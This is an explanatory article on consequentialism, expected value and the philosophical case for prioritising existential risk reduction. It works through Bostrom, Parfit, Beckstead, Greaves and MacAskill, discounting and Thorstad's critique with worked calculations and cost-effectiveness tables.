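# Consequentialism and the priority of existential risk

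## What do consequentialism, expected value and existential risk mean?

Consequentialism is the view that whether an act is right depends only on how good its consequences are compared with those of the alternatives. Existential risk is roughly the risk that humanity dies out early or permanently loses its prospects. Some consequentialists argue that reducing this risk has more expected value than almost anything else people could do, mainly because the future could contain vastly more lives than the present. The technical terms in this argument have fairly standard meanings, but much of the dispute over it concerns their details.

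### Consequentialism and its parts

The best-known consequentialist theory is utilitarianism. Its classic proponents, Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, held that an act is right if and only if it produces a greater balance of pleasure over pain, counting everyone, than any alternative open to the agent. Suppose someone has promised to help a friend move house but would now rather stay at home. A classic utilitarian gives the promise itself no weight. If breaking it is wrong, it is wrong because of the consequences, such as the friend's disappointment.

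The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* splits classical utilitarianism into eleven claims, most of them logically independent, and a consequentialist can drop several. G. E. Moore dropped the claim that pleasure is the only good and counted beauty and knowledge as well. Others give extra weight to people who are badly off, or care about average rather than total well-being. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* gives the survival of our species as one aim that a consequentialist might put at the centre of morality. Even the theory that an act is right if it increases the number of goats in Texas has a consequentialist form. So an objection to utilitarianism often doesn't apply to other forms of consequentialism. The case for putting existential risk first depends little on the claim about pleasure and much more on the claims that additional good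 lives add value and that future people count as much as present ones.

A consequentialist theory combines an axiology, which ranks outcomes from better to worse, with a claim about what one ought to do given that ranking, usually that one ought to bring about the best outcome available. Two people can share an axiology on which five survivors make a better outcome than one, but disagree about whether a surgeon may kill a healthy patient whose organs would save five others who will die without transplants. Strong longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our most important decisions today. Thornley's *Summary*, a digest of a paper by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, similarly distinguishes a version of this view about the value of actions from a version about what people should do.

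Consequentialists also disagree about which consequences count. Suppose Alice buys a bus ticket for a runaway teenager who needs money to get home, and the teenager dies when the bus crashes in a freak accident. Objective consequentialists judge acts by their actual results, so they think Alice acted wrongly, though some add that nobody should blame her. Subjective consequentialists think she acted rightly, because they judge acts by the results expected at the time. If Bob fails to notice the rot on the hamburger he feeds his children, he does not foresee their illness, but he easily could have. A standard that considered only what Bob foresaw would be too lenient. One natural fix is to judge acts by the results the agent's evidence supports expecting.

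These standards yield two senses of "ought". One objectively ought to do whatever would in fact turn out best, and subjectively ought to do whatever is best in light of the evidence. Reasoning about existential risk nearly always concerns the subjective ought, because nobody knows which disasters would have happened. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, accordingly treats the probability of a risk as something like the confidence an ideally reasonable observer would have on present evidence. In his example, an empty cave is still unsafe, in the sense that matters for your decision, if you cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives there.

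### Expected value

The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EV(a) = Σ p(o|a) · V(o)

Here *a* is the act, *o* is a possible outcome of that act, p(o|a) is the probability of *o* given that the agent does *a*, and V(o) is the value of *o*.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Staying dry while carrying the umbrella is worth 5, getting wet is worth 0, and staying dry without it is worth 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected value of 5, since the walker gets 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it has an expected value of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

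If the three values change to 4, 2 and 8, the walker still ranks the outcomes in the same order. But taking the umbrella now comes to 4 and leaving it comes to 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the advice flips. Calculating expected value therefore requires knowing how much better one outcome is than another, as well as their order. For the same reason, anyone arguing that preventing extinction should take priority has to show how much worse extinction is than an ordinary disaster.

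A rescue coordinator has one helicopter. She can send it to a boat and save 10 people for certain, or send it to search for a ship with 100 people aboard, with a 20% chance of finding them in time. If value is the number of lives saved, the boat has an expected value of 1 × 10 = 10 and the search has 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 0 = 20. The search would have the higher expected value at any chance of success above 10%. But if she chooses it, there is an 80% chance that she saves nobody and the 10 people on the boat die. If that happens, an objective consequentialist will conclude that she ought to have sent the helicopter to the boat, while a subjective consequentialist who maximises expected value will hold that she chose correctly and was unlucky.

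Many people would hesitate to order the search, and they are not obviously confused. (Whether anyone should do such sums before acting is a further question, since most consequentialists offer a criterion of rightness rather than a daily method.)

### Why maximise expected value?

One argument appeals to the long run. If the coordinator faces a hundred independent choices like this one, always choosing the boat saves 1,000 people, while always choosing the search saves 2,000 on average. The chance that the search saves fewer than 1,000 is only about 0.2%. More generally, by the law of large numbers, the average result over enough independent repetitions of the same gamble is almost certain to be close to the expected value.

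The law of large numbers is a good reason to maximise expected value in a casino or an ambulance service, where similar choices recur, but a much weaker reason when the choice comes only once. Samuelson, in *Risk and Uncertainty*, complained that people misread the law, for instance when they refuse a single favourable bet but agree to a long enough series of the same bet. The law also requires the repetitions to be independent. Human extinction meets neither condition, because it can happen at most once, and ten thousand people who each give money to prevent the same catastrophe all share a single draw.

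The other main argument needs no repetition. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about preferences between lotteries, meaning options that carry known probabilities of various prizes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out its four axioms, which come in plain words to this:

- **Completeness.** Of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
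- **Transitivity.** If she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then she likes C at least as much as A.
- **Continuity.** If B lies between A and C in her ranking, there is some gamble between A and C that she finds exactly as good as B.
- **Independence.** Mixing the same chance of some third prize into two options does not reverse her preference between them.

Anyone whose preferences satisfy all four axioms behaves as if she were maximising the expected value of some utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. The axioms also have some appeal in their own right. Someone who violates transitivity by preferring B to A, C to B and A to C would pay a little to swap C for A, then trade A for B and B for C, and end up where she started with less money. She could lose money this way repeatedly. Continuity implies that people would accept a small enough chance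 of death for $10. Those who find this odd, because they think they would refuse any such risk, would still take one by crossing a road to pick up a $10 note.

Independence is harder to defend, because of a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. But when the choice is between a 34% chance of $2,400 and a 33% chance of $2,500, many prefer the chance of $2,500. The second pair is the first with a 66% chance of $2,400 removed from both options, so by Independence a person's preference should not change. No utility function fits both choices. Some decision theorists treat this pattern as a common mistake, while others treat it as evidence that a reasonable person may care about certainty for its own sake.

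Even if all four axioms are true, the theorem guarantees only that *some* utility function exists. Suppose the rescue coordinator prefers the boat, and her preferences fit a function that assigns 0 to saving nobody, 1 to saving ten people and 4 to saving a hundred. The search is then worth 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, which is less than 1, so she violates no axiom by sending the helicopter to the boat. To conclude that she should choose the search, one has to add that saving a hundred lives is ten times as good as saving ten, and that her utilities should follow that measure of goodness. Bostrom openly makes the first assumption, taking two similar lives to have twice the value of one for simplicity. Many consequentialists would agree with him, but the support has to come from axiology, since the axioms don't imply it.

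The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) still describes expected utility as the prevailing account of how to choose means to one's ends, though it lists aversion to risk among four major challenges to the theory. In the helicopter case, the search may well be the right choice, but a consequentialist who gives extra weight to the worst outcomes can disagree. Such disagreements become sharper when the probabilities are tiny and the values enormous.

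### Existential risk

An existential risk is a risk of an existential catastrophe, which Bostrom defines as either the "premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or lasting damage that rules out most of the good future such life could have had. He divides such catastrophes into four classes. In human extinction, humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity, a state close to the maximum feasible economic productivity and control over nature. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches maturity. In flawed realization, it reaches maturity in a way that is dismal and irreparable. In subsequent ruination, it reaches maturity with good prospects but later ruins them.

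Extinction is neither necessary nor sufficient for an existential catastrophe, though people often use "existential risk" and "extinction risk" interchangeably. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains why the extinction of our species is not sufficient. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, and extinction as late as physics allows would not be a catastrophe in any sense relevant to decisions. *Homo sapiens* might also evolve into a different species, or be replaced by successors with the same capacity for intelligence and well-being. That need not be a loss from an impartial point of view, which is why Bostrom writes of Earth-originating intelligent life and not of one biological species.

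An existential catastrophe need not involve extinction. A nuclear war or pandemic could leave a small population living at subsistence level, and advanced civilisation might never re-emerge. A totalitarian regime could use advanced technology to take permanent control of the world and keep most future people in misery. Humans survive in both cases, possibly for a very long time, but most of what the future might have contained is lost.

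The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Greaves concludes that potential is best understood as expected value, so that an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. She rejects the reading of potential as the best future still possible, using the example of a global dictatorship that has a 1% chance of falling. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a free future is worth 100 and a future under the dictators is worth 1. If freedom was previously secure, the takeover reduces the expected value of the future from 100 to 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.99. The best possible future is still worth 100, so on the reading she rejects, no potential has been lost. Greaves deliberately leaves "large" vague and thinks either 50% or 90% would be reasonable.

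The words "brings about" also matter. Suppose the dictatorship is in fact permanent, but its subjects discover this only years later. Their estimate of the future collapses when they find out, but on Greaves's preferred account the catastrophe was the takeover, and the discovery only revealed it.

Bostrom does not define an existential catastrophe as bad all things considered, although he thinks it usually would be. Whether early extinction would be terrible, and how terrible, depends on one's theory of value (axiology), especially one's view of people who would otherwise have come into existence.

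### Deontology

The main rivals of consequentialists are deontologists, who deny that the rightness of an act depends only on the value of its results. Most of them accept side-constraints, which are moral prohibitions, such as the one on killing the innocent, that hold even when breaking them would produce a better outcome. In the transplant case, a deontologist will normally forbid the surgeon to kill the healthy patient, even if the five are dying because someone tried to murder them and one killing would therefore prevent five. Deontologists usually also accept prerogatives, which are permissions to do less than the best. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), people commonly think that a parent may save their own child even if that means not saving two others. One can accept either idea without the other, and Samuel Scheffler argued in 1982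 that prerogatives are defensible but constraints are not. Deontologists also disagree about how firm the constraints are. McNaughton and Rawling report in *Deontological ethics* (2011) that Roman Catholic moral theology has traditionally treated the ban on intentionally killing the innocent as absolute, while other deontologists allow breaking a constraint when that is the only way to avoid catastrophe.

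## How does the argument get from good outcomes to existential risk?

Consequentialism alone doesn't put existential risk ahead of anything else. A consequentialist who thinks that humanity's future will be short, or that nobody can do much about its length, has no special reason to worry about extinction more than about malaria. The priority needs several further claims, some about the facts and some about value. Authors state them in different ways, but most versions come down to something like this:

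1. Humanity could last a very long time, so the expected number of future lives is vast.
2. Each additional good life makes the world better, and by about the same amount however many others there are.
3. When people live makes no difference to how much their well-being matters.
4. An existential catastrophe would permanently prevent most of these lives, or most of what would be good in them.
5. People alive now can reduce the probability of such a catastrophe by a non-negligible amount.
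6. The value of an act with uncertain results is its expected value.
7. Other ways of doing good don't have comparably large expected effects on the far future.
8. Therefore, reducing existential risk has more expected value than almost anything else people could do.
9. People ought to do what has the most expected value.
10. Therefore, people ought to put reducing existential risk first.

Premise 1 is a forecast of how many people there might be. It bears on value only if their lives would make the world better (premise 2) and this value does not shrink with distance in time (premise 3). Premise 4 makes the loss permanent, and premises 5 and 6 allow one to multiply that loss by a small change in its probability. Premise 7 is easy to overlook, but it matters because if curing malaria also made civilisation much more likely to survive, the argument would support curing malaria. Deontologists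 can accept the first eight steps, since premise 9 is the first claim about what people ought to do.

### From Sidgwick to maxipok

The claim about time is the oldest part of the argument. In *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, Sidgwick (1907) asked how far people should consider posterity when its interests seem to conflict with their own. He answered that when someone lives can't affect the value of their happiness from a universal point of view, so a utilitarian should care about posterity as much as about contemporaries, except insofar as people are less sure how their acts will affect posterity or whether it will exist. That uncertainty enters the expected value as a probability and gives no reason to count future happiness for less.

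Derek Parfit added an argument about how much extinction would lose in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed that the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he thought most people would say the opposite. Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so if humanity survives, nearly all of its history may still be to come.

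With today's population of about 8 billion, the smaller war would kill about 7.9 billion people, and the larger one would kill 80 million more. If only deaths count, the first 99% of deaths would be 99 times as bad as the last 1%, and Parfit is wrong. He is right only if the people who would never be born also count. On a fairly cautious estimate of 100 trillion future lives, killing the last 1% would lose over 12,000 times as many lives as killing the first 99%. The comparison also assumes that the 80 million survivors of the smaller war would rebuild. If they couldn't, that war would itself be an existential catastrophe, and most of the difference between the two wars would disappear.

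Parfit was ranking outcomes, whereas Bostrom (2003) drew a practical conclusion in *Astronomical Waste*, though he started from what looks like an argument for developing technology quickly. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has roughly 10^13 stars. If each star could support 10^10 people, delaying settlement of the supercluster by a century would lose about 10^23 potential lives, or more than 10^13 a second. If the settlers were simulated minds, the loss would be about 10^29 lives a second. A utilitarian who considered only this loss would want to speed up technology as much as possible.

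Delaying space settlement would lose only a small part of the future's value, whereas extinction would lose all of it. Suppose that a settled supercluster would last a billion years and be about equally good throughout. Delaying settlement by 10 million years would then lose 1% of the value, about the same expected loss as adding one percentage point to the chance that settlement never happens. Because galaxies last for billions of years, Bostrom estimates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. Realistic policies might change the date of settlement by years or decades, so reducing the risk matters far more than settling sooner. He concludes that for standard utilitarians, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

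In his 2013 paper on existential risk as a global priority, Bostrom turned this conclusion into a rule of thumb called maxipok. It tells people who are acting out of impersonal concern for humankind to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. His simplest calculation in support of it doesn't involve space at all. If a billion people live on Earth at any time for a billion years, and each of them lives for about a century, there will be 10^16 lives. Cutting existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, which is 10^-8, is then worth

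10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8

lives in expectation, or a hundred million. This treats any cut in risk as securing a share of the whole billion years, and Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that simplifications like this one make such figures much too high.

Bostrom also gives a far larger example, and the arithmetic in it is wrong. He estimates that a technologically mature civilisation could support at least 10^52 lives, allows only a 1% chance that this is correct, and considers cutting existential risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point. These inputs multiply to

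10^52 × 10^-2 × 10^-20 = 10^30

lives. Bostrom's stated answer is a hundred billion times a billion lives, which is 10^20, so he understates his own result by a factor of ten billion. His conclusion would follow from either number. It is a little unsettling, though, that an error of this size makes no difference. Nobody has much of an intuitive grip on quantities this large, so readers can't count on noticing when one of them is badly off.

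Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, spells out the assumptions about value in more detail. He divides history into periods, such as centuries, scores each for how well it goes, and adds up the scores. This assumes that a century of people living good lives is better than an empty one, and that a period's score doesn't depend on when it occurs or on what happens in other periods. He calls the last assumption Period Independence.

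Beckstead defends Period Independence with a story. World leaders decide that an asteroid deflection system is well worth building, mainly for the sake of future generations. Scientists then discover that life on Earth was planted by people who now live in an unreachable part of the universe, and that a great many of those people have had wonderful lives. It would be odd for the leaders to conclude that asteroids now matter much less, but they should conclude this if extra good lives are worth less the more of them there have already been. The story works well against that view but less well against someone who cares about, say, variety across the whole of history, and he allows that his method may need adjusting for such concerns.

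Beckstead gives civilisation at least a 1% chance of lasting a billion years and, if it does, at least a 1% chance of spreading through space and lasting 100 trillion years. Its expected duration is therefore at least 10 billion years. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million is worth 10,000 years of civilisation, while making the present century go twice as well is worth one extra century, or a hundredth as much. This comparison leaves out the long-run side effects of ordinary good deeds, which he thinks could be significant. He also doesn't think maxipok follows, because a lasting change in values, for example, might make the whole future slightly better without averting any catastrophe. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* takes up a similar challenge to maxipok.

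### How many people could there be?

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, start from benchmarks for how long humanity might last. Mammal species typically survive for between half a million and 6 million years, and Earth should remain habitable for about a billion. If humanity lasted a million years, with 10 billion lives a century, there would be 10^14 future lives. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, get the same number by multiplying a 0.1% chance of lasting the full billion years by 10 billion lives in each of its 10 million centuries.

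The future could hold many more lives if people settle space or if there are digital minds, meaning conscious minds that run on computers. Greaves and MacAskill take six scenarios from Newberry's *How many lives does the future hold?* (2021) and assume that digital minds would matter about as much as human ones.

| Scenario | Duration (centuries) | Lives per century | Future lives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
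| Earth, lasting as long as a typical mammal species | 10^4 | 10^10 | 10^14 |
| Earth, with digital minds | 10^4 | 10^14 | 10^18 |
| Solar System | 10^8 | 10^19 | 10^27 |
| Solar System, with digital minds | 10^7 | 10^23 | 10^30 |
| Milky Way | 10^11 | 10^25 | 10^36 |
| Milky Way, with digital minds | 10^11 | 10^34 | 10^45 |

Because these totals differ by so many powers of ten, the expected number of future people tends to depend mostly on the largest scenario that someone takes at all seriously. A 50% chance of no future people only halves the expected number, while a small chance of a very large future can multiply it many times over. If someone who expects 10^14 future lives comes to assign a 1% credence to a trillion lives a century for 100 million years, that future contains 10^18 lives, so the 1% contributes 10^16 and raises the expected number about a hundredfold. A 0.01% chance that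 biological humans fill the Milky Way contributes 10^32, so it hardly matters how one spreads the other 99.99% over smaller futures.

Newberry puts the expected number of future lives at around 10^30, which is remarkably low for a plain average over the scenarios in the table. The average is that low only if the largest scenario has a probability of at most 1 in 10^15, and one would have to be extraordinarily confident to rule out something so speculative to that degree. One could conclude that the future is worth even more than Newberry estimates, or that averages this sensitive to guesswork are a poor guide to action. Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate is at least 10^24. But they don't want their case to rest entirely on tiny chances of speculative futures, so they also test it with 10^18 and 10^14, the latter of which leaves out both space settlement and digital minds.

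### Why would the effects last?

A long future matters to present decisions only if some present acts have lasting effects, and many probably don't. If the benefits of a new road halve every 20 years, only about 3% of them arrive more than a century after it opens. Greaves and MacAskill use "washing-out hypothesis" to mean that the expected differences between acts generally fade like this, fast enough for near-term effects to matter most. They accept that it holds for some decisions.

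Their exceptions involve persistent states, which tend to last for an extremely long time once the world enters them. Greaves and colleagues compare the world to a golf ball that the wind blows around a putting green. The ball keeps moving while it is on the turf, but if it drops into a hole it stays there. If one persistent state is better than another, an act can have lasting expected effects by changing the odds that the world ends up in the better one.

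Extinction is the clearest case of a persistent outcome, because the chance that humans would evolve again is tiny. Survival also persists, but less reliably. If humanity faced a 10% risk of extinction every century, surviving this century would gain it only about ten more centuries on average. Other possible persistent outcomes don't involve extinction. In one of Greaves and MacAskill's examples, an authoritarian leader hands control of the world to a superintelligent AI that shares his goals, and the AI keeps his ideology in place for as long as civilisation lasts.

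Greaves and MacAskill give the conclusion about value an exact form, which they call axiological strong longtermism. It has two parts, both about the most important decisions that people face today, such as how a society should spend unrestricted money or which career someone should choose:

- Any option that comes close to being the best overall also comes close to being the best for the far future.
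- For any such option, the far-future benefits are much larger than the near-future ones.

The far future here begins about a century from now, and "benefits" are expected improvements over wasting the money or time. The argument for the thesis is that a condition called benefit ratio holds, meaning that the largest far-future benefits available without net harm in the near future are many times greater than the largest available near-future benefits.

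An example with invented numbers shows how the condition leads to the thesis. Suppose the best available near-future benefit is 1 and the best far-future benefit without near-term harm is 100. Some option is then worth at least 100 in total, so any option within 10% of the best is worth at least 90. At most 1 of that can come from the near future, so at least 89 must come from the far future, which gives the second part of the thesis. The first part also follows, because 89 is close to 100, but only if options that do net harm in the near term are excluded. Otherwise there might be an option with a far-future benefit of 1,000 and a near-term harm of 950, and an option worth 100 overall could be far from the best for the far future. Whether the condition is true in practice depends on how much risk a given sum of money can remove, compared with what the same money would do for people now.

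### Does it matter when people live?

All these estimates count a life in a million years as much as a life now. Economists often discount future benefits, partly because people will probably be richer later, so an extra pound will do less for them. That reason has nothing to do with how much people matter, whereas pure time preference gives well-being less weight merely because it comes later.

If future lives are discounted at 1% a year, one life now equals about 21,000 lives in 1,000 years, since 1.01^1000 is about 21,000. With a constant population, the whole future is worth only about as much as a hundred undiscounted years, however long it lasts. Bostrom's 10^16 lives on Earth amount to 10^7 a year, so discounting reduces them to about 10^9. The cut in risk that was worth a hundred million lives is then worth about ten. Discounting also weakens the case for safety over speed, because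 reducing risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of only about one year, instead of 10 million. Bostrom thinks his conclusion could survive some discounting, but the rate would have to be tiny. Even at 0.1% a year, the cut in risk that was worth a hundred million lives is worth only about a hundred.

The argument therefore depends heavily on the claim that timing doesn't matter. Most philosophers accept this claim, largely because of examples like one from Parfit that Beckstead repeats. Someone buries broken glass in a forest, and a child steps on it either 10 or 110 years later, suffering the same injury. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the earlier injury counts as over a hundred times worse, which is very hard to believe. Greaves and colleagues ask whether to save one person from torture in ten years or two people in a hundred years. At a discount rate of 1% a year, one should save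 the one person, which seems clearly wrong.

In *Discounting for climate change*, Greaves surveys two further arguments for a zero rate. Suppose that Sarah could live in this century or the next, and that living in the next would be slightly better for her and make no difference to anyone else. Someone who discounts may still have to rank her living later as the worse outcome.

The other argument concerns the past. If the discount applies to the past as well as the future, a death 1,000 years ago was 21,000 times as bad as a death today, which is absurd. If it applies only to the future, people's judgments change as time passes. For example, suppose Ben discounts at 60% a day. On Monday, he chooses one doughnut on Tuesday over two on Wednesday. By Wednesday, he cares equally about past and present doughnuts and regrets his choice, although he has learned nothing new and could have predicted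 the regret. Greaves notes that Ben never tries to reverse his decision while he still can, so this inconsistency is arguably milder than some others.

Some discounting may be needed to give a sum over an infinite future a definite value, but the economist Partha Dasgupta points out that any positive rate would do this, even one far too small to affect practical decisions. Partiality is a more serious reason to discount. The economist Kenneth Arrow argued that a generation may favour itself, much as parents may favour their own children. He also calculated that, under some plausible-looking assumptions, a fully impartial generation would have to save over two thirds of its income for people who will probably be richer. In *The only ethical argument for positive δ?* (2022), Mogensen defends a version he calls discounting for kinship, which he thinks works best for decisions that concern the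 global community as a whole, such as those about climate change. In *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, Beard and Kaczmarek argue from equality and special duties that moral concern should decline over time.

The usual reply, from Beckstead and others, is that partiality affects what people must do, not how good outcomes are. A father who saves his own daughter needn't think that her death would be worse for the world than another child's. If that is right, partiality supports a prerogative to favor people close to us, but it doesn't show that later lives are worth less.

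Even someone who builds partiality into the value of outcomes needs a further argument for a constant annual discount rate. People living 5,000 years from now and people living 50,000 years from now are strangers to us to about the same degree, so it is hard to see why concern for them should keep falling by 1% every year. If every distant person instead counted for a thousandth as much as a person alive now, Bostrom's hundred million lives would count for as much as a hundred thousand present lives.

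## How much good does reducing the risk do for the money?

A vast future is a reason to spend money on existential risk only if the money reduces the risk. Greaves and MacAskill test this by comparing what $100 can do for the far future with what it can do for people alive now. Their near-term benchmark is insecticide-treated bednets, which protect people from malaria. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2020 that bednets save a life for about $4,000, which is 0.025 lives per $100. Greaves and MacAskill leave out whatever bednets do for the far future. It would be a suspicious coincidence if handing out bednets were also the best way to help people in a million years.

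GiveWell's 2021 estimates were about $5,000 per life saved for bednets and $3,000 for vitamin A supplements, so the benchmark could reasonably be from 0.02 to 0.033 lives per $100. The difference hardly matters, because the other inputs are uncertain by factors of thousands.

### What does $100 buy?

The estimate for AI has the fewest steps. In a 2018 survey of 352 AI researchers, the median respondent put the existential risk from human-level machine intelligence at 5%. Greaves and MacAskill use a much lower figure to be cautious, and then estimate how far money would help:

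- The chance of an AI-driven catastrophe at least as bad as extinction over the coming century is 0.1%, or 10^-3.
- Careful spending of $1 billion would avert 1% of these catastrophes, or 10^-2.
- So $1 billion reduces existential risk by 10^-3 × 10^-2 = 10^-5.
- $100 is 10^-7 of $1 billion, so it reduces the risk by 10^-12.

If the future holds 10^24 lives in expectation, spending $100 on reducing the risk does as much good as saving 10^12 lives. The equivalent is a million lives if the future holds 10^18, and 100 lives if it holds 10^14.

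For asteroids, they put the chance that one at least 10 km across hits Earth in the next 100 years at 1 in 150 million. They assume that such a collision would have a 1% chance of causing extinction, and that early warning would cut this chance by a twentieth. Finding all the remaining asteroids of this size would cost at most $1.2 billion, so $100 reduces the risk of extinction by about 3 × 10^-19. NASA's Spaceguard Survey, which had found most of the large asteroids near Earth by 2012 for $71 million, reduced the risk far more per dollar, but that work is already done, so new money can't fund it.

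The pandemic estimate comes from a 2017 paper by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who used three methods to estimate the risk of an extinction-level pandemic. Greaves and MacAskill average the two lower estimates and get a risk of about 1 in 22,000 over 100 years. They assume that spending $250 billion on health systems would cut this risk by 1%, so each $100 would reduce the probability of extinction by about 2 × 10^-16.

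| Lives saved, or the equivalent, per $100 | 10^24 future lives | 10^18 future lives | 10^14 future lives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spaceguard Survey (past) | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Further asteroid detection | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bednets (near-term benefits only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

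If there are 10^24 or 10^18 future lives, everything in the table does more good per dollar than bednets. If there are 10^14, AI work is the only option still open that does more, by a factor of 4,000. Further asteroid detection does nearly a thousand times less good per dollar than bednets, and pandemic preparedness does slightly less. The pandemic figure is probably too low for the best available projects, since $250 billion is at the top of the range of expected costs and the money goes to health systems in general.

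Anyone who sets aside space settlement and digital minds has to rely on the AI estimate, for which Greaves and MacAskill admit there is no hard quantitative evidence. Its weakest input is the assumption that $1 billion would avert 1% of AI catastrophes. That figure could be far too high without changing the ranking, since $1 billion would do as much good as the same amount spent on bednets even if it averted only one AI catastrophe in 400,000. But it is hard to say what evidence would show whether the true figure is above or below that threshold.

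These inputs also date from 2021. If the chance of catastrophe is 5%, as the median survey respondent thought, each dollar does 50 times as much good. As spending grows, each extra dollar does less good, because people presumably fund the best projects first. Open Philanthropy, which Greaves and MacAskill described as the only major foundation with a focus on AI risk, was spending under $30 million a year on it when they wrote. They say this neglect is crucial to their argument, and they aren't sure strong longtermism would still be true if the world already spent 10% of its income on the far future.

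They also have a fallback. If no current project does more good for the money than bednets, but research would probably find one that does, then funding the research could have the higher expected value. So could investing the money until a good opportunity appears. To defeat the argument on grounds of tractability, a critic has to show that no such opportunity exists now and that none is likely to turn up later, which is hard to do. However, the fallback only helps if later donors and governments act on what the research finds.

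### What if the danger never passes?

All the far-future entries in the table multiply a small cut in risk by the total number of future lives. This is correct if surviving the present danger would secure a future of that size, but not if humanity would face similar dangers in every later century.

Thorstad makes the point with a distinction between period risk, the chance of catastrophe in a single period such as a century, and cumulative risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe over many periods. If the period risk is always r, the cumulative risk over N centuries is

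1 − (1 − r)^N

Bostrom calculates that a cut of 10^-8 in existential risk is worth a hundred million lives, where the risk is cumulative over ten million centuries. If the risk is the same in every century, it has to be below about two in a million per century for humanity to have at least a 10^-8 chance of lasting that long. Many longtermists put the risk this century at 15% to 20%. On those assumptions, achieving a cut that looks tiny requires people to make every century about 100,000 times safer than this one.

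People alive now can probably do something about the risk in their own century, and much less about the risk in the year 50,000. The value of a cut that lasts only one century is easy to work out. At a constant risk r, the chance of surviving the first i centuries is (1 − r)^i, and adding up these chances gives the expected number of centuries that humanity survives:

(1 − r) + (1 − r)^2 + (1 − r)^3 + … = (1 − r)/r

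Now reduce the risk by f in this century only. The chance of surviving this century rises from 1 − r to 1 − r + f, and every term in the sum grows in the same proportion, so the total becomes (1 − r + f)/r. The gain is therefore

f/r centuries

Removing all of this century's risk (setting f equal to r) gains exactly one century, however high or low the risk was. People who reach the next century face the same prospects as people today, so making this century safe does not improve what comes after it.

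Cutting this century's risk from 20% to 19.8% gains 0.002/0.2 = 0.01 centuries, or one year. With 10 billion lives a century, that is still 100 million lives, so the cut would be well worth making at almost any price governments normally pay to save lives. But the gain is no longer astronomical, and ordinary spending can compete with it. At a constant risk of 20%, the AI estimate for a future confined to Earth falls from 100 lives per $100 to 0.05, only twice as many as bednets save. At a constant risk of 1%, it is one life per $100, or 40 times as many as bednets.

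If the risk is permanent, cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is worth one-twentieth as much when the risk is 20% as when it is 1%, because the people saved can expect a much shorter future. These results reverse a common argument for more work on existential risk, which stresses how high the risk is. A higher risk may be easier to reduce, however, which would offset at least some of the loss in value. If a given sum always removes the same *proportion* of this century's risk, the two effects cancel and the level of risk makes no difference to how much good the money does.

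### How do other risks affect the value of biosecurity?

The same problem arises when people reduce one risk and leave the others alone. People saved from a pandemic by better biosecurity can still die in a nuclear war, so preventing the pandemic saves less of the future than it would in an otherwise safe world. Millett and Snyder-Beattie didn't allow for this. They assumed that, without a biological catastrophe, Earth would have a population of 10 billion for a million years, or 10^16 life-years. They divided the cost of $250 billion by the expected number of life-years that a 1% cut in biological risk would save.

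Thorstad adds the other risks. Let r be the total risk per century and b the biological part. A 1% cut in b lowers the total by 0.01b, and if the cut is permanent, the expected number of centuries rises by

1/(r − 0.01b) − 1/r = 0.01b / (r(r − 0.01b))

If the cut lasts only for this century, the formula for f/r gives a gain of 0.01b/r. The table shows the resulting cost of saving one year of life. For comparison, Thorstad assumes that the best global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

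| Method | Biological catastrophes per century | Original estimate | Permanent cut, r = 20% | Permanent cut, r = 1% | This century only, r = 20% | This century only, r = 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.005 to 0.02 | $0.13 to $0.50 | $50 to $200 | $0.25 to $0.50 | $250 to $1,000 | $25 to $50 |
| 2 | 0.0000016 to 0.00008 | $31 to $1,600 | $12,500 to $625,000 | $30 to $1,500 | $60,000 to $3.1 million | $3,000 to $150,000 |
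| 3 | 0.00005 to 0.00014 | $18 to $50 | $7,100 to $20,000 | $18 to $50 | $35,000 to $100,000 | $1,800 to $5,000 |

(Thorstad's printed tables have $5.00 where this one has $0.50 in the original estimate, and $13 where it has $25. His own inputs give the figures shown here.)

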